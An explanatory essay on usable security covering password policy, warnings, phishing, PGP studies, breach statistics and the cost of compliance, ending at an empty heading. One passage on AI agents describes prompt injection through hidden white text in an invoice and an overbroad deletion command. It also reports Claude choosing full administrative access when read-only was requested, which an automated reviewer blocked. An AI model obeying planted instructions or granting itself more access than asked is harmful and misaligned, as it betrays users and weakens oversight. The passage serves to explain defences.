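# User-centred security: designing for the people who use a system, and what to do when they are its weakest point

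## Why security depends on what users do

User-centred security is an approach to computer security that makes usability a primary goal of security models, mechanisms and software. Mary Ellen Zurko and Richard Simon named it in 1996. It starts from the observation that most protections work only if somebody does something correctly. For example, a strong password stops protecting an account once its owner types it into a thief's website, and a warning doesn't help if the reader clicks it away. Researchers still disagree about what should follow from this, and the disagreement now extends to AI agents, which are language models with tools that let them act, for example by running commands, sending mail or buying things. Some agents ask a person to approve their actions first, which makes that person part of the protection.

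Security is usually a secondary task, something people must do while trying to get other work done. A clerk who mistypes a payment will probably hear about it, because payments are her work. If she approves a dangerous request, her work may continue with no sign that anything has happened.

### One morning in an accounts department

A clerk has to pay a supplier by noon, but her password has expired. Payne and Edwards (2008), in *A Brief Introduction to Usable Security*, describe how the rules for choosing a new one have grown. In 1979, Robert Morris and Ken Thompson described a program that asked for a longer password if the user chose fewer than six letters of a single case. Advice from 2005 called for at least eight random characters, including capitals, small letters, digits and special characters. The clerk has to know the rules, invent a password unlike the ones she uses elsewhere,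 and remember it tomorrow. She should also check that the page asking for her old password really belongs to her employer. Payne and Edwards allow that such rules might improve security, but say they also encourage people to write passwords down in plain sight.

A clerk opens a supplier's website to fetch an invoice and gets a full-page warning from the browser. A website proves its identity with a certificate, a small file in which an organisation the browser trusts confirms that the operator controls the site's name. The warning appears when the certificate has expired, carries the name of another site, or comes from an organisation the browser does not recognise. The cause may be a technician who forgot to renew the certificate, or an attacker who is intercepting the connection to read what the clerk sends.

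A message like this is a security prompt, which interrupts a person for a decision about safety. To answer it well, the clerk needs to know what a certificate proves and notice which fault the browser is reporting. She should then close the page and ring the supplier, which may take twenty minutes she does not have. Even the absence of a warning has not always been good evidence of safety. Smith (2003), in *Humans in the Loop*, reported that a malicious server could imitate the signs of a secure connection in many browser configurations of the time.

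The clerk next receives an email in the supplier's name, asking her to sign in to see a corrected invoice. It may be phishing, which means deceiving people, usually with a false message or website, into giving up credentials or access. Employees used to learn to look for spelling mistakes. The *2025 Data Breach Investigations Report* (2025), part of a yearly study by the American telecoms company Verizon, considers that advice out of date because false messages now appear to come from colleagues, partners and suppliers, and some attackers spend months building an acquaintance first. So the clerk must notice the address behind the link and know which addresses the supplier really uses. The safe response is to leave the link alone, contact the supplier by a route she already trusts, and report the message.

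The attacker might telephone instead. Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* (2026) distinguishes phishing from pretexting, in which the attacker invents a situation and persuades the victim in a live exchange. The victim can take time to check an email, but when a caller says that a payment is overdue, she has to judge his story while he is still telling it.

By eleven she has her invoices, along with a folder full of duplicates, and she tells an AI agent to clear the duplicates out. The agent responds with a tool call, which is one action that an agent requests through a tool. Here the action is a command for her computer to run, and the agent's software shows it to her in an approval prompt, a security prompt that asks a person to allow or deny a tool call:

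`find invoices -name "*copy*" -delete`

This command deletes every file in the invoices folder whose name contains "copy". That includes "Invoice 88 copy.pdf", which she wanted to delete, but also "signed photocopy of contract.pdf", two folders further down. To catch the mistake, she has to know that the asterisks stand for any text, that the search includes subfolders, and that the deletion bypasses the recycle bin. She also has to remember how a colleague named the scanned contracts.

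Deleting the contract would be overreach, an action that goes beyond what the person asked for. In that case, the agent has misjudged an innocent instruction. But the same prompt may also be her last chance to stop a prompt injection, in which somebody makes the agent act against its user by hiding instructions in material it reads. An attacker could, for example, use white text on a white page in one of the invoices to instruct the agent to send the whole folder to a stranger.

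Claude Code, a programming agent from the AI company Anthropic, used to ask by default before it ran commands or changed files. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the resulting "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) announced that new sessions on several Anthropic plans would instead default to an automated reviewer, a model that allows or blocks the agent's tool calls in place of the person. Suppose the clerk's employer has kept the manual setting.

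An intelligent adult with time to spare could handle any of her four decisions, but part of the trouble is that they keep coming. The share of all prompts that mark a real danger is the base rate. If it is one in a thousand, someone who allows everything unread will be right 999 times out of a thousand, which teaches her not to read the prompts. Habituation is the decline in attention to a signal that recurs without consequence, and approval fatigue is habituation to approval prompts. Researchers who study warnings measure the adherence rate, the share of warnings after which people take the safe course, and the click-through rate, the share after which they do not. A user can avoid some prompts by setting a standing rule, a decision made in advance to allow, ask about or refuse a kind of action, but she then has to foresee the cases the rule will cover.

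The damage a mistake can do depends on what the person or program making it is allowed to do. Under the principle of least privilege, each person and program should have only the access their current task requires. A mistake or break-in can then affect only what that access covers.

Payne and Edwards quote a principle for interface designers from the researcher Ka-Ping Yee: the most comfortable way to do a task should also be the one that grants the least authority. AI agents do not reliably follow this principle on their own. Anthropic reports that one of its staff asked Claude to set up read-only access to billing, but Claude chose a role with full administrative control of the account, which an automated reviewer blocked. People also find the principle hard to apply by hand. Cloud services divide access so finely that, in Verizon's judgement, an informed decision about who needs what is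 almost impossible under the usual time pressure.

### Three things people mean by "the weakest link"

The weakest link is the part of a system that an attacker can defeat most easily. People in the security industry have long said that users are the weakest link. This can mean at least three things, each of which needs its own evidence: that users cause many breaches, that they are the easiest target, or that they are to blame.

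The usual evidence that people's behaviour contributes to breaches is a figure from Verizon's annual report on data breaches. The 2026 edition covers more than 22,000 breaches between November 2024 and October 2025, counting only incidents in which an unauthorised party is confirmed to have obtained data. Verizon found a "human element" in 62% of them, compared with 60% the year before. It considers the difference too small, given its margins of error, to deserve much analysis.

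The 62% excludes deliberate wrongdoing by insiders but is otherwise broad. The 2025 edition explains that Verizon counts a breach if a person was a "gating factor" in it, meaning that somebody had to click, pick up the phone, visit a website or otherwise take part before the breach could go further. Attacks that run automatically from start to finish are not counted. DomainTools (2025), a security firm that contributes data to the study, reprints that year's breakdown: abuse of credentials 32%, social actions such as phishing 23%, errors 14%, and contact with malicious software 7%. These add up to 76%, more than that year's total of 60%, because one breach can fall under several headings, as when an attacker steals a password with a phishing message and then logs in with it.

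Two of those headings, abuse of credentials and errors, do not necessarily involve a gullible employee. Abuse of credentials means that an attacker used somebody's login details, and investigators sometimes cannot find out how the attacker got them. Errors may involve no attacker at all. In the 2025 edition, most of the end-users whom Verizon lists as the source of a breach had sent something to the wrong recipient.

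The total also depends on how attacks are classified. The 2024 edition put it at 68%, and *Tackling Modern Human Risks in Cybersecurity*, from SANS, a company that sells security training, cited that figure to support the view that people are the greatest risk to an organisation. Verizon later found that it had wrongly classified some automated ransomware attacks as social ones, and lowered that year's figure to 61%.

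Even the corrected figure does not rank people against other causes. A gating factor is something without which the attack would have stalled, and an attack can have several. In the 2026 data, people's actions played a part in 62% of breaches, and other companies, such as suppliers and software vendors, in 48%. These add up to 110%, so at least 10% of breaches involved both. Although people's actions play a part in most breaches, other causes are not confined to the remaining 38%.

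There is a good argument that users are the cheapest target for an attacker, although a count of breaches does not measure the attacker's costs. Suppose that each employee falls for a given message only one time in a hundred, and that an attacker sends it to 300 of them. If their mistakes are independent, the chance that at least one falls for it is 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95%. The attacker needs only one success, and copying the message costs almost nothing. Smith quotes the researchers Anne Adams and Angela Sasse as saying that hackers give more attention to the human link than security designers do.

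But the easiest target can change. In the 2026 edition of Verizon's report, software flaws became the most common way into an organisation, at 31% of breaches, up from 20% a year earlier. Phishing accounted for 16%, stolen credentials for 13% and pretexting for 6%. (These shares leave out breaches that began with an error or with an insider's misuse of access.) Organisations had fully repaired only 26% of the flaws that a US government catalogue lists as under active attack, and a full repair took a median of 43 days. For an attacker who knows of such a flaw, breaking into an unrepaired server may be easier than deceiving an employee. In simulated attacks, the median success rate by voice call and text message was 40% higher than by email, which is some evidence that how hard it is to deceive people depends on how the attacker reaches them as well as on who they are.

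A user can cause a breach and be the easiest way into a system without being to blame. Blame also requires that the person could reasonably have been expected to act differently. Suppose a company's support staff often ask employees for their passwords because nobody has set up administrator accounts on the office computers. A stranger rings an employee, says he is from support, and asks for her password, and she gives it to him. Her action caused the breach, and she was plainly the easiest way in. But she did what the company had taught her to do, so the fault lies mostly with whoever let the practice develop.

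There is evidence that such cases are common. Adams and Sasse (1999), in *Users Are Not the Enemy*, found that users compromise security mechanisms, sometimes knowingly. They traced this behaviour in many cases to how organisations had implemented the mechanisms and to what users had never learned. Users can still deserve some blame, as when an administrator shares a password for convenience despite a rule that was clear and easy to follow. But Sasse, Weirich and Brostoff (2001) argue in *Transforming the “weakest link”* that blaming users will not by itself produce a more effective system, and that designers have to deal with the causes of the behaviour.

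The security industry still tends to blame users for its problems, as Nather complained in *People in Security*, writing as an adviser at the security company Duo. An opposing piece in the same exchange argued that mental shortcuts, which served our ancestors well, may be the greatest human weakness in security. That is a reason to expect mistakes, and if anything it counts against blaming users, since it is hard to blame the one person whose shortcut went wrong when everybody takes them.

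There are four main proposals for keeping systems secure if people go on making such mistakes. One is to fit the mechanism to its users, on the view that a protection ordinary people keep getting wrong is badly designed. Another is to take users' effort into account, so that they may be right to ignore advice if following it takes more time than preventing the harm is worth. Some designers would take the decision away from users and have software or an administrator make a safe choice beforehand. Others would train users, because attackers will always find somebody to talk to and people can learn to recognise and report them.

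## The case for fitting security to the user

The recommendation to fit security to its users goes back at least to 1975, when Saltzer and Schroeder's *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* set out eight principles for protecting information on a computer that several people share. Most of them, such as least privilege, concern the machinery. "Psychological acceptability" concerns the people who operate it, and has two parts.

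One part is that the interface should be easy enough for users to "routinely and automatically apply the protection mechanisms correctly". A mechanism fails this standard if people can use it only with the manual open or on a quiet day. The other part is that the mechanism should match the user's own picture of what she wants to protect. Suppose a manager thinks "only people on the Leeds project may read this", but the computer requires a list of account names for every file. She has to translate her wish into that list, and do it again whenever somebody joins or leaves the project. Saltzer and Schroeder expected users to make errors if they had to translate their wishes into a very different language.

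They drew their principles from experience rather than experiments, and offered them as warnings. A designer who departs from a principle should check that doing so does no harm.

Zurko and Simon observed in *User-Centered Security* (1996) that fail-safe defaults (refusing access unless somebody has explicitly granted it) and least privilege had become standard ideas in security. But they found very little work on making security easy to use, which they attributed partly to the military roots of the research. Armed forces select and train people to follow procedures precisely, however onerous, so the designers of early secure systems were under little pressure to make the procedures easy.

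Zurko and Simon use an example from a book by Morrie Gasser to show how a design can cause mistakes even in people who understand it. Every new file on a shared computer needs a default setting for who may read it. Unix, a widely used operating system, let users choose this default for a login session. Suppose a clerk spends the morning on price lists, which everyone may read, and starts on salary letters after lunch. Unless she remembers to change the default, everyone can read the letters too. Two other systems, Multics and VMS, attached the default to a directory instead. On those systems, she can make the salary directory private once, and every letter she creates in it will be private. She needs no more knowledge than before, and she no longer has to remember to change a security setting when she switches tasks.

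### Three routes to usable security

Zurko and Simon described three ways to arrive at better designs. One is to apply ordinary usability testing to a secure system, for example by showing people paper mock-ups or watching them use the finished product at work. Zurko and Simon found only two published studies of this kind since 1985. In one, Clare-Marie Karat's team set a usability target for a security application and reached it by testing and revising mock-ups. In the other, William Mosteller and James Ballas logged the error messages that users of a secure system received, and found that the pattern of errors did not change as people gained experience. The study covered only one system, but it gives a reason to doubt that users adapt to a bad interface over time.

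A developer can also add security to software that people already find usable. Most work of this kind dealt with groupware, which lets several people work together, because groupware designers already had to think about how users affect one another.

Zurko and Simon expected most from the remaining approach, which is to decide what the security should do by starting from users' needs. They saw PGP ("Pretty Good Privacy"), a program for encrypting email, as a step in this direction. Anyone who encrypts a message needs to know that the key she is using belongs to the recipient. An earlier scheme relied on a hierarchy of official certifiers for this, whereas PGP let each user decide whose word to accept. But Zurko and Simon doubted that casual users could manage their keys safely, and three years later two other researchers tested a newer version of the program.

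### Twelve people try to encrypt an email

PGP uses public-key cryptography, in which each person has a public key and a private key. Anyone can use the public key to encrypt messages to its owner, who decrypts them with the private key, which nobody else has. So somebody who wants to send a secret to five colleagues needs each colleague's public key. If she encrypts the message with her own public key, only she can read it. She can also sign a message with her private key so that the recipients can check that it came from her.

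In *Why Johnny Can't Encrypt*, Whitten and Tygar (1999) chose to test PGP 5.0 because its interface, with labelled buttons and pictures of keys and padlocks, was good by the standards of ordinary software. They suspected that those standards were not enough for security. Their twelve participants were aged 20 to 49, had all attended college and were used to email, but none could describe the difference between public and private key cryptography. Each played a political campaign coordinator who had to send the candidate's planned itinerary to five colleagues in a signed and encrypted email. The participants had 90 minutes and the manuals, and a tester replied to their emails as the colleagues.

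Four of the twelve succeeded. Three accidentally sent the secret unencrypted while exploring the program. Two noticed at once, but the third seemed to think the program had encrypted the message automatically, and he never worked out how to encrypt anything. Seven people encrypted the message with only their own public keys, so their colleagues could not read it. Two of the seven eventually got it right after fairly explicit hints from the tester. One participant generated a new key pair for each of his colleagues, and did not correct the mistake even when they wrote back that they could not decrypt his email.

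Some of the trouble came from features of the screen. For example, PGP displayed a person's public and private keys as a single icon. Three participants who wanted to publish their public keys were afraid of sending out their private keys too, because they could not select one without the other.

Whitten and Tygar also gave a more general explanation, that security differs in five ways from the tasks ordinary interfaces serve. It is a secondary task, so people put off learning about it and assume that it is working. It often involves abstract rules about who may access what, which come naturally to few people besides programmers. The software can give little useful feedback, because the correct setting is whatever the user wants, which only she knows. Mistakes may be irreversible, because someone who leaves a secret unprotected, even briefly, can never be sure that nobody copied it. Finally,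 an attacker needs only one gap, and someone who learns security the way she might learn a spreadsheet, by trying things out and ignoring the parts she doesn't need, may leave one without knowing it.

They therefore define security software as usable if its intended users reliably become aware of the security tasks they need to do, can work out how to do them, avoid dangerous errors, and feel comfortable enough to keep using the software. In ordinary software, an "undo" command fixes most errors, so designers can let people make them.

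Twelve people are enough to show that a program has serious problems, but too few to estimate how common each problem is. The test was easier than real life because the instructions told participants to sign and encrypt, which at work they would have had to think of themselves. But it was harder than Whitten and Tygar's own standard, which allowed a novice "a few hours of reasonably motivated effort". Three of the people who failed had apparently grasped by the end that they needed their colleagues' keys and might have managed with another hour, although few people would spend a whole morning learning to send one email.

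### Why people work around password rules

The PGP participants were novices using an unfamiliar program, but employees use passwords every day and still have trouble with them. Adams and Sasse collected 139 responses to an online questionnaire, about half of them from employees of one technology company. They then interviewed 30 people from that company and a construction firm.

Half of the people who answered the questionnaire wrote their passwords down in some form. One employee said he had to because the company made him change his password every month. Half of the respondents linked their passwords through a common element, and many did so by changing "name1" to "name2" when a password expired. This satisfies a system that requires a new password every month, but an attacker who has seen the old password can easily guess the new one. It also doesn't help people remember their passwords,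 because they confuse similar ones.

Other workarounds depended on how people divided up their work. The technology company gave each employee an individual password even for teamwork, for which users thought the team should share one. At the construction firm, one department's policy was to use group passwords even for personal material such as email, which users firmly rejected. Both groups wanted passwords to match the way their work was divided, and Saltzer and Schroeder had warned about this kind of mismatch between a security mechanism and its users' expectations.

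Adams and Sasse blamed such workarounds on poor communication as well as the design, and argued that the two make each other worse. Security departments followed the military need-to-know principle and told users little, so users made up their own ideas of what attackers do. One thought his wife's maiden name would be hard for a stranger to guess, although names are among the easiest passwords for a cracking program to find. Security staff saw weak passwords, concluded that users were careless, and made the rules stricter. This gave users more to remember, so they wrote more down. Once they had got round one rule, they also lost respect for the others.

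At the construction firm, where protection was weak and the threats were obvious, users took exemplary care of their own passwords. This counts against the idea that people are careless by nature, but it also suggests that behaviour can improve without redesigning the mechanism, if people see a reason for it. Adams and Sasse therefore asked for better information and training as well as better design.

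Their study relies on what people said about themselves. Sasse and colleagues added records from the British telecoms company BT, where security staff blamed the rising number of password resets on a few careless "repeat offenders", employees who asked for six or more resets a month. Six months of helpdesk logs refuted this belief by showing that ordinary users accounted for 91.7% of resets. Sasse and colleagues concluded that more than 90% of users could not cope with their passwords, but this does not follow, because the figure is a share of resets, not of users. It would be the same if a tenth of the staff had each forgotten a password once and everyone else had coped.

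Sasse and colleagues also asked 144 BT employees about their passwords, and found that they had 16 each on average. Interviews and login records showed that people rarely forgot a password completely. Instead, they remembered it almost correctly, or recalled an old password or one for another system. People cannot forget an item on demand, so every forced change leaves an old password in memory to compete with the new one. Forced changes take up working time, and they can also lead people to choose worse passwords. In the interviews, users who had to keep changing theirs became increasingly desperate for something they could remember, and chose passwords that were easier to guess.

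### Yee's guidelines

These studies are more useful for identifying mistakes than for working out what a designer should do instead. In 2002, Ka-Ping Yee offered designers ten guidelines. They treat a computer as a set of actors, such as programs and other people, that can affect the user, and are meant to keep each actor's power in line with what the user expects.

Some of the guidelines concern how an actor gets authority. Payne and Edwards quote one, about the most comfortable way to do a task. Another is that an actor should receive the user's authority only through an action that she understands as granting it. For example, when she attaches a file to an email, she chooses the file and allows the recipient to read it in a single step.

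Others concern keeping track of that power and taking it back. The user should be able to see who can do what, withdraw permissions she has given, and never be led to believe she can do something she cannot. Yee (2004), in *Aligning Security and Usability*, notes that some browsers let a user accept all cookies from a site at once, but she could have difficulty finding that decision again if she changed her mind. (Cookies are small records by which a site recognises a returning visitor.) In PGP, a user could revoke a key, but the program did not announce this to anybody else, and Whitten and Tygar feared that some users would assume it had.

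A further group is about telling things apart. The interface should distinguish between objects and actions where the difference matters to the user, and make them look different in ways an attacker cannot imitate. The user also needs a reliable channel to the parts of the system that control permissions. Windows can provide one by requiring a key combination before login. Ordinary programs cannot intercept this combination, so a fake login window cannot respond to it.

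Yee's example of a missing distinction is the double-click, which on Windows and Mac computers both opened documents and started programs. A document is usually harmless, but a program got complete access to the user's account. Worms such as MyDoom and Sobig spread by email because people double-clicked on attachments, some of them intending only to read what was inside. Yee suggested that a double-click should start only programs in the Applications folder, where most Mac users already put them, and should just display anything else. This would have blocked the worms' main route with almost no inconvenience to users, though it would not have helped against a harmful program that somebody had deliberately installed. Yee thought that asking "Do you really want to start this application?" every time would have been a poor remedy.

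The last guidelines concern the language in which the user and the computer communicate. She should be able to state a safe policy in terms that fit her goals, and see the effect of an action before she takes it. Zurko and Simon complained that the usual lists of who may access a file were the "assembly language of security policy", so low-level that only an expert could expect to get them right the first time. PGP fell short on showing effects in advance, because before deleting any key it asked only whether the user really wanted to delete "these items". That is good enough for a public key, which she can usually get again, but if she deletes a private key and has no backup, she can never again read the messages that people encrypted for her.

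The guidelines are based on examples like these. They give a designer a good list of things to check, but examples can't show how many errors following the guidelines would prevent.

### How the US password rules changed

US officials later took up one of these recommendations in their password rules. According to Sasse and colleagues, the password policies of their time were usually based on federal guidelines from 1985, which called for a pseudo-random mixture of characters, a different password for each system, and regular changes. In 2017, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US standards agency, advised in its guidelines that services "should not" require mixtures of characters or regular changes. The fourth revision, in 2025, changed "should not" to "shall not", as the reference site Rolling Thunder Security notes for the rule on mixtures.

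Revision 4 also raised the minimum password length from 8 characters to 15 when the password is all a person needs to log in. NIST's *Authenticator and Verifier Requirements* allows 8 characters if the person also needs something else, such as a code from their phone. A service must force a change if there is evidence that somebody has compromised the password. It must check every new password against a blocklist of common, expected and compromised ones, explain any rejection, and limit failed login attempts. It must also allow password managers, which store passwords and can generate them.

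NIST's appendix *Strength of Passwords* explains that the agency gave up composition rules, which require particular kinds of character, because people respond to them predictably. Someone who would have chosen "password" is likely to choose "Password1" if she needs a capital and a number, and "Password1!" if she also needs a symbol. Attackers can try these variations early, so the rules add less protection than they seem to.

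The case for long passwords is partly arithmetic. Saltzer and Schroeder had already calculated that there are 26⁴, or 456,976, passwords of four letters, which a computer trying a million a second would exhaust in about half a second. An American keyboard has 95 printable characters, counting the space, so there are 95⁸, or about 6.6 × 10¹⁵, passwords of eight characters. Fifteen lowercase letters allow 26¹⁵, or about 1.7 × 10²¹, 250,000 times as many. An attacker who has stolen a service's stored passwords in scrambled form and can test ten billion guesses a second would need about eight days to try every eight-character password, and more than 5,000 years to try every combination of fifteen lowercase letters.

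However, this calculation assumes that people choose passwords at random, and they do not. A user can reach 15 characters by typing "password" twice. NIST tells services to check the whole password against the blocklist, not the words inside it, so they would reject this one only if the list included "passwordpassword". A minimum length may therefore lead to predictable passwords too, although a password manager avoids this by choosing the password for the user.

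NIST argues, much as Adams and Sasse did, that excessive requirements frustrate users, who then work around them in ways that weaken security. It also relied on analyses of stolen password databases, which showed that composition rules had brought less benefit than first thought, so it could drop them without losing much. Part of the work has moved from the user to the service, which has to maintain the blocklist, limit guessing and store passwords in a form that is hard to unscramble.

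Still, NIST acknowledges that phishing and programs that record keystrokes work just as well against a long, complex password as against a simple one. It bases its argument on how people choose passwords and how attackers guess them, and does not compare how often attackers broke into accounts under the old rules and the new ones.

### Does ease of use cost security?

Many security specialists have believed that anything that makes a system easier to use also makes it easier to attack. In a talk also called *User-Centered Security*, Zurko contrasted the two cultures behind this belief. Karat's "User's Bill of Rights" holds that when people have a problem using a system, the system is at fault, while a security handbook from The Open Group, an industry consortium, warned that technology alone cannot make up for users' errors.

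Yee replied that security restricts operations with undesirable results, and usability makes operations with desirable results easier to reach. The two conflict only when the computer lacks the information to tell these operations apart. With default file permissions, for example, the computer has the information it needs once the clerk has put a letter in the salary directory, and the easier design is also the safer one. Yee blamed much of the apparent conflict on adding security or usability to a nearly finished product. Security added late tends to consist of extra settings and prompts, and usability added late tends to hide decisions from the user or loosen the defaults.

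This shows that making a system more usable does not always make it less secure, but Yee did not extend the claim to disagreements about what people should be free to do. If a music distributor wants to prevent copying that listeners consider reasonable, no interface can satisfy both. Offices have the same problem, because the person who wants to read a file, the person who wants to protect it and the employer are all users of the system.

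Yee also set aside the problem of establishing who the user is, which is the purpose of a password. The account's owner and a thief both want to log in, and the service has to distinguish them by what they can type or show. Making login easier for the owner may therefore make it easier for the thief. NIST lets services accept small typing mistakes, such as a wrong capital at the beginning, but only if this does not make the password too short or much simpler.

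In one case NIST made logging in harder on purpose. Some services sent a request to the user's phone, and she had to compare two codes and press a button to approve it. Attackers sent repeated requests, hoping she would approve one just to make them stop. NIST no longer accepts this method. The user now has to transfer a code from one device to the other, which is more work, but she is unlikely to do it without noticing that somebody is trying to log in.

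Least privilege can also conflict with ease of use, another of Saltzer and Schroeder's principles. To apply least privilege, a system needs to define where a task begins and ends. Zurko and Simon pointed out that few systems did, and that people often work on several tasks at once. Users also find it frustrating to switch on a permission they know they have and obviously need. A designer may therefore have to accept a little more access than necessary or a little more annoyance for users.

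### From finding faults to removing them

There is good evidence that bad design causes errors, but it is harder to show that a better design would prevent them. Most of the PGP participants failed even though they were educated and had instructions, manuals and a plausible reason to succeed, and particular features of the program caused some of the failures. The employees Adams and Sasse studied described how specific rules led them to specific workarounds. But Whitten and Tygar had no second program to compare with PGP, and Adams and Sasse did not measure what happened when a company followed their advice. Karat's team did reach its target by testing and revising, although it worked on only one product and had set the target itself.

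Zurko and Simon spent six months building a prototype to let people write access rules in terms closer to their organisation's own policies, but it was still hard to use. Although the rules were flexible, the prototype applied them according to where a file was stored, and it was often hard to tell how a particular file was protected. The forms also gave users too little context to know whether they had filled them in correctly. Zurko and Simon concluded that protection should depend on what kind of information a file contains, not on where it is stored. By that standard, even the directory defaults they had praised are only a partial solution, because a clerk who saves a salary letter in the wrong directory will still expose it.

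More than fifteen years after the original PGP test, *Why Johnny Still, Still Can't Encrypt* tested Mailvelope, a newer PGP program that works inside ordinary webmail, by asking ten pairs of people to send each other encrypted messages. Nine pairs failed, and BuzzFeed News reported that only one of those nine got as far as exchanging public keys. One participant said that outside the study he would have given up after five minutes and phoned instead. Mailvelope may have been another bad design, or managing keys may be too difficult for most people under any design. If keys are the problem, the remedy is software that encrypts messages without requiring users to manage them.

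## The case that ignoring security advice can be rational

The Mailvelope participant who would have given up after five minutes and phoned instead may have been choosing sensibly. The call would have delivered his message, and he had little reason to think anyone was reading his email. Cormac Herley, a researcher at Microsoft, argued more generally in *So Long, And No Thanks for the Externalities* (2009) that users who reject security advice are usually behaving rationally, because the effort of following it would outweigh the harm it would prevent.

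An externality is a cost that falls on someone other than the person who causes it. Herley's example is a spam campaign of 350 million messages that brought in $2,731 of sales. If one message in a hundred reached an inbox and took two seconds of the recipient's time, recipients lost a total of 1,944 hours, worth about $28,000. Herley thinks people who give security advice make a similar mistake by treating the time of everyone who has to follow it as free.

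### When advice is worth following

Herley's test for a piece of advice is an inequality:

ΔCost < Δp × H

Here p is the fraction of users who fall victim to an attack each year, and Δp is how much the advice reduces that fraction. H is the average harm to a victim, and ΔCost is the effort each user spends per year following the advice. H and ΔCost must be in the same units, such as hours or dollars.

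In Herley's view, advice-givers usually ask only whether the advice reduces the risk at all, which is a much weaker test. Almost any advice passes it. His own test also limits the burden that advice can justify, because advice cannot prevent more harm than the attack causes. If ΔCost is greater than p × H, people lose more by following the advice than they would have lost to the attack. Suppose an attack hits 1% of users a year and each victim spends ten hours clearing up. The average user loses six minutes a year, so a precaution has to take less than one second a day to be worthwhile.

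### Reading web addresses to avoid phishing

Herley applied the test to the advice that users should check a website's address before trusting it. This advice grew as attackers adapted. Users first learned to distrust addresses made of numbers. Attackers then registered misspellings, such as "paypa1" with the digit 1 as its last character, and later put a company's genuine address at the front of a longer address they owned. To catch this, a user has to know that the right-hand end of the site's name shows who controls it. She will also meet exceptions, such as Bank of Ireland, which ran its online banking at an address that did not contain the bank's name.

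Herley put p at 0.0037, meaning that phishing caught 0.37% of US users a year, and supposed that each victim spent ten hours sorting out the consequences. The average user therefore lost

0.0037 × 10 × 60 = 2.22 minutes a year,

or about 0.36 seconds a day. (Herley gives this as the limit for advice that halves the risk, but by his own formula such advice would have to take less than 0.18 seconds.)

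Victims also lose money. Herley estimated US phishing losses at $60 million a year, or 33 cents for each of 180 million adults online. He valued an hour of their time at $14.50, twice the minimum wage, so 33 cents is worth another 1.4 minutes. Altogether, the average user lost the equivalent of about 3.6 minutes a year to phishing. Reading web addresses for a minute a day would take her 365 minutes a year, about a hundred times what she would save even if it protected her completely.

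These figures are rough and date from around 2008. Herley assumed the ten hours and the minute a day, and took the $60 million from his own earlier work. But with a factor of a hundred, the estimates could be well off without changing the conclusion. With his other figures unchanged, phishing losses would have had to approach $16 billion a year before the minute a day was worth spending.

Herley had no comparable figures for passwords, because nobody knew how many accounts attackers had broken into through weak, old or reused passwords. He argued instead from what each rule could prevent. For example, regular changes help only if a thief waits before using the password. He was less convincing about reuse. The average user had 25 accounts and 6.5 passwords, so a different password for each account would have nearly quadrupled the number to remember. Herley thought this would help only against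 phishing or theft by a dishonest employee, but that omits outsiders who steal a site's entire password list. That same year, a breach at the company RockYou exposed 32 million passwords. *Usable security* (2011), an issue of the magazine *Interfaces*, noted that thieves could try such passwords on other sites, but also raised the question of why fraud had not risen accordingly.

Herley's extreme case was the certificate warning. He knew of no evidence that one had ever saved a user from harm, since phishing sites hardly ever used certificates. But he thought attackers avoided certificates because they might trigger a warning. If so, the warnings may have deterred some attacks, and we can't tell how many from the number of victims.

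### The compliance budget

Herley's inequality applies to each piece of advice separately, but the demands on a user also compete for the same effort. Beautement, Sasse and Wonham (2008), in *The Compliance Budget*, proposed that employees are willing to put only limited effort into security, and that employers should manage this willingness like any other budget. Each demand uses some of it up, and past a certain threshold employees start to work around the rules.

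Suppose a clerk has already changed three passwords this week, and her computer logs her out whenever she stops typing for a few minutes. Her employer now asks her to phone suppliers to confirm any change to their bank details. This may be the most useful precaution, and it would easily pass Herley's test, but she has already run out of patience.

In *Designing for the Human Element in Security*, Sasse lists what employees weigh when they decide whether to comply. They consider the physical and mental effort of complying, the delays to their work and the trouble of restarting it, as well as the risk of sanctions and of financial loss or damage to the organisation's reputation. Their decision depends more on how burdensome compliance seems to them than on what an observer could measure.

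The proposal is based on interviews with 17 employees of two large commercial organisations, who explained why they did or did not comply with security policies. Seventeen interviews can show what people take into account, but not where the threshold lies or whether willingness to comply runs out suddenly or gradually.

In *"Comply or Die" Is Dead*, Kirlappos, Beautement and Sasse (2013) drew more evidence from 126 interviews at an energy company and a survey of 1,256 employees. Half of the employees in their interview analysis had shared passwords to give colleagues quick access to a system, because getting official permission "would take ages". In one survey scenario, a team with a deadline could not open some shared files, and setting up access took about a week. The survey offered four workarounds, all of which broke the rules. The most popular, chosen by 32.6%, was to email the restricted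 files to the whole group, although respondents rated it the second riskiest. Many commented that missing the deadline would have definite consequences, while a breach was only a possibility.

Employees sometimes worked around security rules because they had no way to follow them, however willing they were. For example, they copied files to their laptops because the network drive was full.

An employer can add up the demands it makes on its staff. Wendy Grossman pointed out in *Human factors* (2009) that demands on the general public are much harder to add up, because the companies a person deals with see no benefit in coordinating their demands. Herley compares these companies to villagers who overgraze a common pasture. The experts who advise the public do not agree on priorities either, as Reeder, Ion and Consolvo found in *152 Simple Steps to Stay Safe Online* (2017) when they asked 231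 of them for the three most important pieces of advice for a user with little technical knowledge.

### Thirty-two password diaries

In *The True Cost of Unusable Password Policies* (2010), Inglesant and Sasse reported the burden that password rules placed on people during an ordinary week. They asked 32 employees to record every password use for four or five working days, then interviewed them. Fifteen worked at a university and 17 at a financial company, 12 of them in its security team. The usable diaries contained 982 password events, and the participants had 144 different passwords between them.

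Both organisations required passwords to contain a mixture of characters. The university required a new password every four months and rejected anything similar to the previous 12. The financial company required one every 90 days, but accepted a small change to the old one. Nine of the 15 university employees admitted writing down their main password, at least for the first few days or because they seldom used it. Nobody at the financial company wrote down their network or computer login.

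Forgetting a password at the university could mean two hours without access to some systems. One employee kept postponing a compulsory password change because she was too busy to risk being locked out. People rarely changed passwords voluntarily. Leaving aside those with enforced changes, participants changed only ten of the 144 passwords more than once a year, and changed five of those only because they kept forgetting them.

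The financial company's rules allowed very weak passwords. At least three of its five participants outside the security team described passwords such as an object on their desk followed by a number, but considered them secure or fairly secure. The study cannot isolate the effect of the university's stricter rules, because the two workplaces differed in other ways and many of the financial company's participants were security specialists. But university employees said they wrote passwords down because the rules stopped them from using their normal method of inventing them.

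How often people had to enter a password was a poor guide to how much it bothered them. At the financial company, 317 of the recorded uses were for unlocking a computer after leaving the desk. Participants did not find this very disruptive, because they had usually just come back from a break. A demand in the middle of a task can therefore disrupt people more than several between tasks, and counting only the seconds spent would leave out this difference.

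### Rare disasters and other people's losses

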